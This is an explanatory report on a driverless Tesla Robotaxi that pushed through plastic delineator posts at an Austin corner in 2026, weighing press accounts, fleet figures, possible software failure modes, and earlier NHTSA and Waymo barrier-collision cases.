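# The Tesla Robotaxi that drove through bollards in Austin, August 2026

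## Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin before the crash

On 17 August 2026, a Reddit user posted a video of a driverless Tesla taxi in Austin, Texas. The taxi turned into a street corner closed to traffic, stopped several times, then pushed through the flexible plastic posts around the corner and drove on with its passenger. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported no injuries (*Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim*, 2026).

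The car was a Model Y, an ordinary Tesla SUV with a steering wheel and pedals. It was part of Robotaxi, Tesla's ride-hailing service, in which customers order a car through an app and Tesla's software drives. When the service began in June 2025, a Tesla employee rode along on every trip. By August 2026, most or all of the Austin cars had no employee on board. Tesla calls such cars "unsupervised", though "driverless" is the more common term. Both terms can include cars that get help from a remote employee.

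### Launch with safety monitors

Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Riders needed an invitation. Those invited appear to have been mainly social media influencers and Tesla supporters, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight within a geofence, a boundary outside which the service accepts no trips. The geofence enclosed about 20 square miles (Juurikas, *Tesla robotaxi roundup*, 2025).

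On every ride, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor could stop the car or call for help but had no wheel or pedals within easy reach. The driver's seat stayed empty, and Tesla did not let riders use it. Smart Cities Dive asked Tesla what a monitor could do to prevent an accident and got no answer. *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that chase vehicles also accompanied the early taxis.

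On 1 September 2025 Tesla began offering trips on highways, and for those trips it moved the monitor into the driver's seat. In a statement quoted by ArenaEV (2025), the company called this "a self-imposed cautious first step". The monitor stayed on the passenger side for trips that kept to city streets.

### Removal of the monitors

In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the company was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. On 22 January 2026 he said that Robotaxi rides for customers had started without safety monitors, as Sriram (2026) reported in *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin*. But Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on artificial intelligence, wrote in a post reproduced by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that Tesla would mix a few unsupervised cars into a fleet that otherwise kept its monitors, and would raise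 the proportion over time.

Using data from the monitoring website Robotaxi Tracker, Dnistran found that only one car, not "a few," gave driverless rides on the first day, and that eight did a month later. The Drive (2026) reported in the week the rides began that a rider's video showed Tesla employees still monitoring the driverless taxis by following them in separate cars.

For the next several months, an Austin customer might get a car with or without a monitor. This mix seems to have ended shortly before the crash. Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 rides in Austin over two weeks in August, and none had a monitor on board, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Licence plates that the tracker had earlier marked as supervised were appearing on driverless rides. Tesla did not announce the change, so the evidence comes from riders, and a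 sample of 170 rides could miss a few monitored cars.

### Other cities

Tesla began driverless service in Dallas and Houston on 18 April 2026, with one car in each city at first, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up*. It expanded to Miami on 3 July and to Orlando and Tampa later that month, according to Juurikas (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*. Including Austin, six metropolitan areas then had driverless rides, three in Texas and three in Florida.

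The expansion ran behind Tesla's schedule. In January the company had told investors that it would enter seven new metropolitan areas by the end of June, but it entered only Dallas and Houston by then, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In late July, Tesla was still preparing to enter Phoenix and Las Vegas.

Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a person behind the wheel, because it lacks the approvals California requires for autonomous rides. Some counts of the Robotaxi fleet are much higher because they include these cars. In late April, 107 of the 165 Robotaxi vehicles that observers had seen in the previous 30 days were in the Bay Area.

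### Driver assistance, automated driving and Level 4

Tesla sells private owners a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates, and can follow a route through city traffic. The person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. A footnote in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, reads, "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous." Engineers and regulators call this driver assistance, meaning that the human is still the driver, however much the software does.

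An automated driving system takes over that role. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* defines it as hardware and software that can together perform "the entire dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes working the controls, watching the road and reacting to what happens there.

The department takes its categories from SAE International, an engineering standards body whose scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Full Self-Driving in a customer's car is Level 2, meaning the car controls both steering and speed while a human supervises. At Level 3, the system does the driving under limited conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system drives within set conditions without needing a person to take over. Those conditions may include a particular area, certain kinds of road and suitable weather. If something fails,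 the system must bring the car to a safe state, such as by pulling over. A Level 5 system has no such limits on where and when it can drive.

A taxi can therefore be unavailable for a trip across town, or stop working in a storm, and still be Level 4. The level describes how a company has divided the work between machine and human, not how well the car drives.

The distinction began to matter legally in Texas on 28 May 2026. Until then, the state had required little of autonomous vehicle companies beyond cameras, insurance and the ability to obey traffic laws, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Since that date, companies that carry passengers commercially without a human driver have needed authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles and have had to list the vehicles they use. Applicants certify their own cars as capable of Level 4. Tesla did so for its Robotaxi Model Ys, although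 it had told regulators that most of its cars have Level 2 driver assistance, according to *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (The Next Web, 2026).

This is not necessarily a contradiction, because a company can run different software in its taxis, limit them to chosen streets, and support them with staff that private owners do not have. But Tesla has not disclosed how it arrived at the Level 4 classification, so outsiders cannot tell which of these differences it relied on.

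### The service area

Tesla's driverless service began in a small part of South Austin. According to Quartz (2026), the company expanded the service area in stages, roughly doubling it each time, and announced on 3 June 2026 that it covered the entire Austin metropolitan area. Tesla's Dallas and Houston services started with very small areas, and in late July the Houston and Miami services still covered only outlying parts of those cities.

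The obvious comparison is with Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In August 2026, Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin and nearly 3,900 across the United States. It was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week, as Alvarez (2026) noted in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*.

After the June expansion, the practical limit on Tesla's Austin service was the supply of cars. Electrek (2026) counted about 20 driverless Teslas for the whole metropolitan area when Tesla announced the expansion, and argued that Tesla was enlarging the boundary, which is easy, while the number of cars and rides stagnated. After the crash, TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* described the Austin fleet as working in a tightly controlled area, a fraction of the size of Waymo's. This fits Tesla's network as a whole, since Waymo's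 covered more than 1,400 square miles in 11 markets by June, but it fits Austin less well after the expansion.

### How many driverless cars there were

Tesla does not publish the size of its fleet. Press reports from the summer of 2026 give figures from 14 to 181, which differ mostly because the reports count different things.

One source is the Texas register, which lists the vehicles each company has entered under its authorisation but does not break them down by city or show how many are on the road on a given day. The other is Robotaxi Tracker, which relies mainly on riders whose phones log their trips automatically. It has published a total of all the driverless cars its contributors have identified and a count of those seen in the past seven days. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, spent the summer of 2026 as an intern with Tesla's Robotaxi team. The Next Web disclosed this connection and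 said it does not make the data wrong.

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 25 | Driverless cars ever identified in Austin (19), Dallas (3) and Houston (3) | Electrek |
| Late April | About 17 | Driverless cars seen in the previous seven days | Electrek |
| 28 May | 42 | Teslas on the Texas register | Insurance Journal |
| June | 14 | Driverless cars seen in seven days, all cities | Electrek |
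| August | About 17 | Driverless cars in Austin, basis not stated | TechRadar |
| 17 August | 181 | Teslas on the Texas register | Alvarez |
| Mid-August | 54 | Cars that gave the 170 logged driverless rides in Austin over two weeks | The Next Web |

Weekly counts of Tesla's active driverless cars show no clear trend. There were about 17 cars in late April, 20 in late May (according to Carscoops) and 14 in mid-June. Several articles written around the time of the crash said that the fleet had shrunk from a spring peak of about 25, but they compared a running total for three cities, which cannot fall, with later counts of recently active cars. The running total had also passed 25 by mid-May, when the tracker listed 39 driverless Teslas, 27 of them in Austin, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026).

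The June figure of 14 shows how small the working service was. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reported that 31 Robotaxi cars were seen in all markets that week, so more than half still had a monitor or a driver. The June figure was also equal to a third of the 42 vehicles on the Texas register. The tracker's contributors may have missed some working cars, which is more likely when a service has few riders.

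The August figure of about 17 is the least reliable. TechRadar did not say which count it came from, and Electrek's April article had given 25 and 17 as two measurements of the same week, so later reports may have repeated them as a before and after. Better data soon replaced it. Robotaxi Tracker was showing 28 active driverless cars across six markets when McKanna found that some of its sources were lagging. After a revision, it showed nearly twice that number in Austin alone, and about 30 more in Dallas and Houston. Ro (2026) reported in *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* that the site listed more than 150 in Texas by 23 August. Part of that increase comes from the new method and part from real growth, and nobody outside Tesla can separate the two precisely.

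The register also suggests growth, since Tesla's entries rose more than fourfold in under 12 weeks. So at the time of the crash, Tesla probably had at least 54 driverless cars giving rides in Austin, and it had registered 181 vehicles for the whole state.

Even the higher number was far below what Musk had forecast. Before the launch he predicted about 1,000 cars "within a few months", and in the autumn of 2025 he promised 500 in Austin alone by the end of that year, a target that was later cut to roughly 60. In 2026 Musk tied faster growth to version 15 of the Full Self-Driving software, a complete rewrite that Tesla had not yet released. According to Ro, people familiar with the company's plans said Tesla was also holding back driverless Model Ys in Austin because it expected the Cybercab, its two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to take over their work. Smart Cities Dive (2026)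 reported that Musk said on the July earnings call that Tesla was adding cars and cities "as fast as humanly possible" while focusing on safety.

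## What the video shows

Nearly everything publicly known about the crash comes from one video. A Reddit user called bladerskb posted it to r/SelfDrivingCars, a forum about automated driving, and wrote in the title that the car rammed through "several" bollards. Electrek described bladerskb as one of a few people who regularly ride Tesla's driverless cars in Texas and film the trips. The camera was in the front passenger seat, beside an empty driver's seat.

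The date of the crash is unknown. Electrek reported that the video appeared on a Monday (17 August) but gave no date for the ride. The Next Web wrote that a passenger had filmed the car "two days earlier", but its only source for the timing was Electrek's report of 18 August, so it probably mistook the date of the news for the date of the crash. The crash happened sometime between 22 January 2026, when Tesla began giving customers rides without a monitor, and 17 August, when the video was posted.

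The video was posted after a Tesla executive praised the service's safety record to investors on a 22 July call, but the crash itself may have happened before that call. August is the most natural guess, and most outlets wrote as if the crash had just happened. Electrek's headline put it "weeks after" the executive's remarks.

### The sequence of events

The car was trying to turn right at a large intersection, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*. It drove into a triangular space on the inside of the corner, where flexible plastic posts are meant to keep traffic out, and stopped.

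According to Electrek, the car then crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and stood still "for a while". Carscoops put the wait at several seconds, but no outlet gave an exact time. *Not quite impeccable*, from the Australian electric-vehicle news site The Driven, adds that the car seemed to be "pulsing the brakes", or repeatedly applying and releasing them.

The car then moved forward between two of the posts, but the gap was too narrow and it hit them with a thud. "It hit em, it hit em," the passenger said. The car continued down the street. TechRadar wrote that it carried on with the journey, but no outlet reported whether it reached the passenger's destination.

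No outlet reported the car's speed, but all of them described it as stopped or creeping just before it hit the bollards. Potter wrote in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, an article for the car site Motor1, that it pushed through slowly. Several headlines make the collision sound more violent than the articles do. Electrek and the Reddit post used "rams", and Carscoops used "bulldozed".

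The word "bollard" can also be misleading, because it often refers to a steel or concrete post that stops a vehicle. Austin Transportation, the city's transport department, calls the plastic kind "delineator posts" and uses them to make a road look narrower. They are easy to install and show drivers where not to go, but they bend when hit and cannot keep a car out.

### How the car got into the corner

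The accounts differ on where the car was before its first stop. Carscoops and The Driven report that it was already inside the closed space and hit the posts on its way out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026), reported that the car stopped several times in front of the posts and finally drove forward into the closed area.

The Carscoops version is more likely. Electrek also wrote that the car had turned into the space before it stopped, and that it then failed to reverse out. A car still on the open road would not have needed to back out. But no outlet explained how the Model Y got past the posts. It may have entered through an open side or a wide gap, or it may have hit a post on the way in.

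An Electrek reader checked the intersection on Google Maps and commented under the article that the car could have reached that position only by driving along a shoulder painted with diagonal hatching. The reader put the distance at what looked like a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres). If so, the car left the proper lane long before the corner, and its error was larger than a badly judged turn.

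The claim in the reader's comment is unverified. The reader used a map rather than a recording of the car's approach, and called the car a Cybercab although it was a Model Y. The comment received 54 likes, but none of the press accounts repeats or confirms the claim.

### The location and age of the posts

Other Reddit users found the crash location on Google Maps by using a building visible in the video that belongs to Texas Orthopedics, a group of medical clinics. Texas Orthopedics lists three offices in Austin (one in the northwest of the city, one on West 38th Street and one on Walsh Tarlton Lane in the south), so the users also had to match the view in the video to a particular street corner. The press accounts mention that they found the location but do not name the intersection.

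Once the corner was identified, the users could look it up in Street View, Google's collection of dated street-level photographs. Electrek reported that the photographs show the posts in place since at least February 2024. That is two and a half years before the video appeared and 16 months before Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, so the posts were not part of a new layout or a temporary closure for roadworks.

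The earliest date that the reports give for the posts is February 2024, but the posts may be older. Potter wrote that they had been there "since early 2024", which treats the earliest known date as the installation date. The Australian sites The Driven and zecar (*Tesla Robotaxi drives into bollards in Austin*, 2026) both gave the posts' age as "at least 3 years", relying on Reddit users. That may be true, since the posts could have been there before February 2024, but neither site cited a dated photograph to support it.

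Press accounts also use different names for the space behind the posts. Electrek called it both a "closed-off lane" and a curb extension, Potter called it a curb extension, and Carscoops described a corner blocked off for pedestrian safety. These descriptions are compatible. A curb extension takes space from the roadway at a corner, so that pedestrians have less road to cross and drivers turn more slowly. A city can build one in concrete or, more cheaply, mark it out on the existing asphalt, where it can still look like part of the road. The City of Orlando's *Curb Extension*, a guide to such projects, says they typically have painted stripes, flexible posts or other upright barriers around them, and it illustrates one that used to be part of a parking lane.

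Austin builds curb extensions this way too. Austin 311, the city's service-request line, answered a complaint about one on Hillside Terrace, in another part of the city, by explaining that the barriers and posts shorten the crossing for pedestrians and that the narrower lane slows vehicles. The corner in the video probably serves the same purpose, although none of the reports quotes the city about it. "Closed-off lane" is the least accurate of the names because it suggests a traffic lane that the city had shut and might reopen.

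### Conflicts between the press accounts

The plainest disagreement is over whether the car moved backward.

| Account | Backward movement | Where the account says its information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Electrek | Backed up, but did not get out of the corner that way | The Reddit video and Reddit users |
| TechRadar | Backed up | The Reddit video and Electrek |
| The Next Web | Reversed | Electrek and TechRadar |
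| 凤凰网 | Reversed | Unnamed media reports |
| Potter | Crept forward "instead of backing out" | The Reddit video, via Electrek |
| Carscoops | "Unable to reverse out" | The Reddit video and Reddit users |
| The Driven | Did not reverse out | The Reddit video and Reddit users |
| zecar | Did not "immediately reverse" | The Reddit video and Reddit users |

The accounts of whether the car reversed are mostly compatible. Electrek's article describes the car rolling back a short way while still inside the corner. Carscoops, The Driven and zecar deny only that it reversed out of the space, or that it did so promptly. Potter's account is harder to reconcile with the others because it lists the car's movements one by one and includes no backward movement.

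The accounts are not independent, so counting those on each side does not help. TechRadar's description of the movements follows Electrek's almost word for word, and The Next Web relied on both. Potter also credited Electrek but described the movements differently, perhaps after watching the clip. The repeated braking may also have rocked the car, and one viewer may have taken this for a short reverse while another did not. It is still most likely that the car backed up slightly at least once, but never far enough to leave the way it had come in.

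The evidence does not fully support Carscoops' word "unable". The video can show that the car did not reverse out, but not whether its software was incapable of doing so, rejected the option or never evaluated it.

The accounts also differ on whether the car detected the posts. The Driven wrote that the car failed to recognise them, then three paragraphs later that it was able to detect them and stop. The Next Web was similarly inconsistent, describing the car creeping and reversing in front of the posts but concluding that it had not identified a fixed obstacle. Electrek and zecar took the stops as a sign that the car had detected something in its way.

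The stops support Electrek's and zecar's accounts. The car stopped several times directly in front of a row of posts, which makes the posts the obvious cause, though a car can also stop for passing traffic or a command from a remote employee. The Driven's two statements can both be true if they refer to different moments. The car did not treat the posts as closing off the corner when it began its turn, but it stopped once it was among them. None of this establishes how the software classified the posts. It could have detected an obstacle without identifying it as plastic or as the edge of a space closed to cars.

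The accounts also differ on two smaller points, the number of bollards and the number of passengers. The Reddit title refers to "several" bollards and Electrek to a row, while Carscoops, The Driven and zecar all say the car squeezed between two. Two is the better figure for the final push, because those three outlets describe the movement in more detail and the passenger's "em" implies more than one. Potter wrote that there were "passengers" in the car, but the other accounts mention only one, and it is unclear from the words on the recording how many people were on board.

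### What the clip cannot show

A camera in the passenger seat records the view from the car and the sound inside it. It does not record which objects the software had detected, which path it had planned or what it had predicted would happen if the car moved forward. 凤凰网, the most careful of the outlets on this point, wrote that the footage could not establish why the car went forward or whether it had misread the lane layout.

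Other outlets filled in some of these gaps by inference. Electrek stated as fact that the car "read a right-turn lane, committed to it", which is plausible but not something a camera could capture. The car did turn right, but no outlet reported the passenger's destination or the software's route, so it is unknown whether the route called for a turn at that intersection.

The clip also doesn't show whether a Tesla employee was in contact with the car. Remote staff communicate with it over a data link, so a car waiting for their instructions could look the same in a passenger's video as one waiting on its own software. Electrek, TechRadar, The Next Web and 凤凰网 all noted that they could not tell which was happening.

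The damage is equally uncertain. Potter wrote that the posts bent and guessed that the harm was limited to "scuffed plastic", while Electrek described a car "knocking down" street infrastructure. Posts of this type can spring back after a car drives over them or break off at the base. No account describes an inspection of the corner or the car afterwards.

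## Why the car may have driven through posts it had stopped for

The car turned into a corner closed to traffic and, after stopping several times among the posts, drove into them. Different faults in the driving software could have caused each of these mistakes. Without the car's internal records, outsiders can only compare the possible causes with how the car moved.

### How driving software turns sensor data into motion

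Engineers have traditionally divided automated driving into stages and written separate software for each. Tesla now trains one neural network (a program that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules) to do most of this work, but the task is still easiest to understand in stages.

The software first has to find the objects around the car. Cameras supply images, and a neural network picks out vehicles, people, traffic lights and other things it has been trained to recognise. The images don't record distance, so the software estimates it from clues such as an object's apparent size and how it shifts between frames as the car moves. Lidar, a laser sensor, measures distance directly by sending out pulses of light and timing their reflections.

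A network that recognises categories of object can miss something that fits none of them. Many systems therefore also estimate occupancy. They divide the space around the car into small blocks and calculate how likely each block is to contain something solid. This lets a car stop for a post without identifying it as a post. Thin objects such as chains are still hard to detect, because they take up few pixels in an image and fill very little of any block.

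The software must also work out where the car is allowed to drive, not just where it would fit. A curb extension made of paint and posts is mostly empty asphalt, so to treat it as closed, the software has to interpret the painted lines and the row of posts correctly or get the information from a map.

Next, the software chooses a path. A conventional planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and gives each a cost. In simplified form:

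cost = (a × collision risk) + (b × rule-breaking) + (c × delay)

The weights a, b and c set how much each factor matters. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner repeats the calculation many times a second as new sensor data arrives.

With a planner like this, a car could stop for an obstacle and later drive into it without losing track of it. Suppose the planner assigns a small penalty to touching a light object and a penalty to waiting that grows over time. The car would wait until the penalty for waiting exceeded the penalty for contact, then move. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether its software makes this kind of trade-off.

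A blocked car can recover by waiting for the obstacle to move, backing out, asking a remote employee for help, or staying where it is until someone collects it. Backing out of a street corner is one of the harder options because the car may have to reverse into an intersection where other drivers do not expect it.

### Tesla's cameras and Waymo's lidar and maps

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the company's approach in October 2025 at the International Conference on Computer Vision. Tesla trains its network "end to end", meaning from sensor data to steering and acceleration commands. The network receives video from the car's cameras, sound, measurements of the car's own motion, and a navigation map with the planned route.

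Elluswamy argued that dividing the system into stages loses information wherever one stage passes its results to the next, and that programmers cannot write rules for every trade-off a driver makes. One of his examples was a large puddle, which a car can drive through or avoid by moving briefly into the oncoming lane. A flexible post in front of a stuck car presents a similar choice. A single network trained on examples would handle it according to what it had learned, with no written rule about posts.

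The end-to-end design makes the Austin crash harder to diagnose, because the software may never pass a finished list of objects to a planner. But Elluswamy said the network can also produce outputs that engineers can read, including a three-dimensional estimate of occupied space. If Tesla kept those outputs for this ride, it could probably check whether the software detected the posts.

The navigation map that Elluswamy mentioned is more like a phone's map than a prior map, which is a detailed record of lanes, curbs and closures made in advance. Electrek reported that Tesla, unlike Waymo, does not use prior maps, so its cars work out the road layout as they drive. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. They compare what their sensors detect with the prior map to find their exact position and notice where the street has changed.

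Musk has long argued against adding sensors. In August 2025 he wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software must decide which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Cameras are also cheap, and people drive without lidar. Supporters of lidar reply that sensors fail in different conditions, so one can make up for another. For example, a camera has trouble in darkness, while lidar supplies its own light. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) criticised Musk for refusing to add the hardware. Waymo's cars have hit gates and chains despite having lidar, so Loynds went too far in also calling object detection a "solved problem".

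A company that depends on prior maps must survey a city before serving it and then keep the map current. Tesla avoids that work, so it can enlarge a service area more easily, but each car has to interpret every unusual corner for itself.

At this corner, a prior map would probably have helped more than lidar. The posts were there before Tesla's Austin service opened, so an up-to-date map should have marked the space as closed. Lidar would have detected the posts, but the car apparently detected them without it. If Tesla can mark a single corner as closed in the map data it already uses, it could fix this error without mapping all of Austin.

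### Four possible explanations

Each explanation for the crash predicts somewhat different behaviour.

| Possible explanation | What the car would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| The software did not detect the posts | Drive into them without stopping first |
| The software detected the posts but read the closed corner as a turning lane | Enter as if making an ordinary right turn, then stop when posts block the way |
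| The software could not plan a way back out | Wait, make short movements, and fail to leave the way it came in |
| The software or a remote employee judged the posts safe to push | Pause, then move forward slowly and keep going after contact |

The repeated stops are strong evidence that the software detected the posts at least some of the time, but it may have detected them unreliably. An object very close to a car can drop out of a camera's view, and a neural network's estimates can change from moment to moment. A car that braked whenever it detected a post and moved whenever it lost track of it would advance in short jerks, which fits The Driven's account of repeated braking. Unreliable detection explains the long pause less well, because a stationary car's view of a stationary post should change little.

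The best explanation for how the car got in is that its software misjudged where it was allowed to drive at the corner. The software may have identified a turning lane that was not there, as Electrek believes, or it may have cut across the corner because the asphalt looked empty. An Electrek reader claims that the car had already driven a long way over painted hatching. This is unverified, but if true, it would make a misidentified lane more likely than a cut corner.

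The same mistake could have contributed to the push. A human driver who turned into the corner by accident would probably realise on reaching the posts that the whole space was closed. The software may have gone on treating the space as a lane and the posts as objects in it, in which case nothing would have prompted it to go back. But this does not explain why the car touched the posts instead of waiting in front of them.

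The car may have had trouble planning a way out. That would fit the middle of the video, when it crept back and forth and then stood still. Carscoops presumed that the car had stopped because it "realized it was now stuck". Earlier crash reports show that Tesla's software can try to reverse away from an obstruction. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's descriptions of 17 crashes. In one from January 2026, a car came to a blocked alley, began backing up, and then hit a wooden electrical pole at 1 mph.

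Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes another case, in which a Tesla in Houston needed remote help to leave a dead-end street in May 2026. So the software could sometimes back away from a blockage, but not reliably. Being stuck did not force the car in Austin forward. It could have stayed where it was, so something must have made moving an acceptable option.

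The software may have rated the posts as safe to push. This would fit the car's slow approach and its continuing down the street after hitting them. A remote employee looking at the camera images could have reached the same conclusion. Tesla has told lawmakers that it lets remote employees drive its cars at under 10 mph, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The car's stops are consistent with either a software decision or a remote employee's.

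The car may instead have been steering to avoid the posts. Carscoops wrote that it tried to "thread its way" between two of them. If the software had classified the posts as harmless, it would have been less likely to aim for a gap. A Model Y is about 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors out, and no outlet measured the space between the posts. If the software overestimated the gap by a few centimetres, the car would have made the same slow movement and thud.

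Tesla's taxis have misjudged narrow spaces before. In January 2026, one hit a parked tow truck with its left mirror while driving through a tight space beside it at 4 mph. In October 2025, another was driving at 18 mph when its mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into a residential street. Both cars were moving along a street, so these crashes do not show what happened among the posts, but they make a clearance error plausible.

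The car kept going after it hit the posts, but this does not establish whether its software had predicted contact and proceeded anyway. Software that had predicted a clear path might have stopped the car on impact. However, it may not have detected such a light impact, or it may have continued because the way ahead was now clear.

The most likely explanation combines several of these. The software probably misread the corner, stopped when posts blocked its path, and failed to find an acceptable way back. Then either the software or a remote employee sent the car forward on the assumption that it would fit between the posts or push past them harmlessly. The evidence is better for the earlier steps than for the decision to go forward.

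### Electrek's claims about sensing and plastic

Electrek drew stronger conclusions from the video. It wrote that "sensing wasn't the problem", because the car had detected the posts and stopped for them, and warned that the car "can't tell plastic from concrete".

The claim about sensing is partly right, because the stops are good evidence that the car detected something in its way. But driving software also has to recognise lanes and closed areas from its sensor data, and engineers usually count that as perception too. Electrek's own explanation, that the car mistook the corner for a right-turn lane, describes a perception failure of this kind. The site placed the fault "upstream of perception", but choosing a path is a planning step, which usually comes after perception.

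The claim also depends on the car having measured the posts' positions accurately. A system can detect a post well enough to stop for it and still misjudge its position by several centimetres. If the car hit the posts because it overestimated the gap, sensing was part of the problem, and lidar's more precise distance measurements might have helped. 凤凰网, by contrast, left open whether the perception system was involved in the crash.

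The video shows one encounter with plastic posts, which does not establish that the car cannot tell plastic from concrete. A car that treated all posts alike could have pushed through them, but so could a car that recognized them as flexible and would have stayed stopped in front of concrete. Determining which explanation is right would require the software's records or a test of the same car with flexible and rigid posts that look alike.

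The 17 crash descriptions that Alvarez reproduced do not settle the question either. Tesla's cars hit rigid objects in several of them, but in none did the software stop for a rigid barrier and then drive into it. In the two cases where a stationary Tesla started moving and struck a fence or a construction barricade, a remote employee was driving. The lack of such a case is weak evidence, because 17 crashes are few and the descriptions are short, but it means that Electrek's warning about concrete is based only on the Austin video.

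Electrek may still be right. Tesla has not shown that its software estimates how stiff an obstacle is. Doing so is hard because a plastic post and a painted steel one can look alike from a distance. Lidar would not solve this either, because it measures an object's position and how strongly it reflects light, and neither shows whether the object will bend.

Electrek also worried about a work zone with people standing behind the posts. Even if a car correctly identified a post as plastic and could push through it without damage, it could still endanger someone on the other side. Electrek said no one was in danger in Austin, but the video does not show whether the car had checked for people or would have behaved differently if someone had been there.

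### Earlier collisions with chains and other obstacles

Before the video appeared, Tesla had reported several low-speed collisions in which its software drove a taxi into a fixed or parked object.

| Date | Place | Speed | Object hit | What the car was doing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Austin | 6 mph | Metal chain | Turning left into a parking lot | Alvarez |
| October 2025 | Austin | 18 mph | Hitch of a parked trailer | Passing a driveway after a left turn | Alvarez |
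| January 2026 | Austin | 4 mph | Parked tow truck | Driving through a narrow space | Alvarez |
| January 2026 | Austin | 1 mph | Wooden electrical pole | Reversing from a blocked alley | Alvarez |
| May 2026 | Dallas | 5 mph | Thin metal chain | Turning right into a parking lot | Electrek |

The chain collisions most resemble the Austin crash, because in each a car turned into a space that someone had closed off. The September 2025 car carried a safety monitor and one passenger. Tesla first reported that an airbag had deployed and the car had been towed, but later corrected the report to say that neither had happened. The Dallas car had no passenger. Electrek described the two cases as the "same maneuver", though one car was turning left and the other right.

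Neither description of the chain collisions mentions the car stopping first, as one would expect if the software detected the chain too late or not at all. The car in the bollard video did stop first, so the chains and the posts probably exposed different weaknesses. A chain is thin and hangs across the full width of an entrance, with open space above and below it. Flexible posts are upright and easier to see, but the gaps between them can look like a way through.

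The two chain collisions happened eight months apart in different cities. The second suggests that Tesla had not fully solved the problem by May 2026, but two cases are too few to tell whether its software was getting better at detecting chains. The crash descriptions do not mention any software change in response.

### NHTSA's investigation of Smart Summon

Some coverage connected the chain collisions with a federal investigation that had just closed. That investigation covered Actually Smart Summon, a feature owners use to move a parked car a short distance by phone, and did not cover Robotaxi. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* wrongly described it as a broader investigation of the tendency of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to hit bollards, chains and gates in parking lots.

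The confusion is understandable, because the investigation covered about 2.6 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. But Summon is a Level 2 system for parking lots and private property, and the person holding the phone is supposed to watch the car and stop it if necessary.

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened the case on 6 January 2025 after reviewing owners' complaints and media reports. In its opening notice, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), the agency raised the concern that users might not have enough time to react when a car was close to an obstacle or out of sight.

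NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026. Its closing summary, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries or deaths. Most of the impacts involved parking gates, cars parked alongside, or short parking bollards, and the summary does not mention chains.

NHTSA found that the incidents typically happened early in a Summon session, when the software or the user failed to fully detect the surroundings or respond to them properly. The phone app did not always show users everything around the car, so they sometimes could not tell that it was about to hit something. In two other crashes, snow blocked some or all of the front cameras' view, and the cars drove into parked vehicles.

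Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Four of them, all in January 2025, made the software better at recognising when something was blocking a camera. After a crash into the arm of a garage gate, an update on 6 February 2025 added a more detailed occupancy network, which estimates where solid objects are around the car. On 20 November 2025 Tesla added object detections from a separate neural network.

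Those last two updates addressed the kind of perception a car needs to avoid a post or a gate. But NHTSA described them as changes to Summon, and it is not clear how much of that software Robotaxi uses. The Dallas taxi hit its chain six months after the November update. That would suggest the update fell short only if the taxi was running it and Tesla had designed it to detect chains.

NHTSA said it closed the case because incidents were rare, at a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions, and caused little damage. It added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect. The investigation therefore did not clear Tesla's software of trouble with bollards, or show that Robotaxi had the same trouble.

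### Waymo's recall over gates and chains

Waymo's cars have hit similar barriers, even though the cars use lidar and prior maps. On 13 May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation that included collisions with gates and chains. Ten days later it asked Waymo about seven such collisions from December 2022 to April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was injured in the 16 collisions.

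Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a federally required filing, attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. That wording covers both failing to detect a barrier properly and responding badly to one the car had detected. Waymo left the section on the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders cannot tell how many collisions were of each kind.

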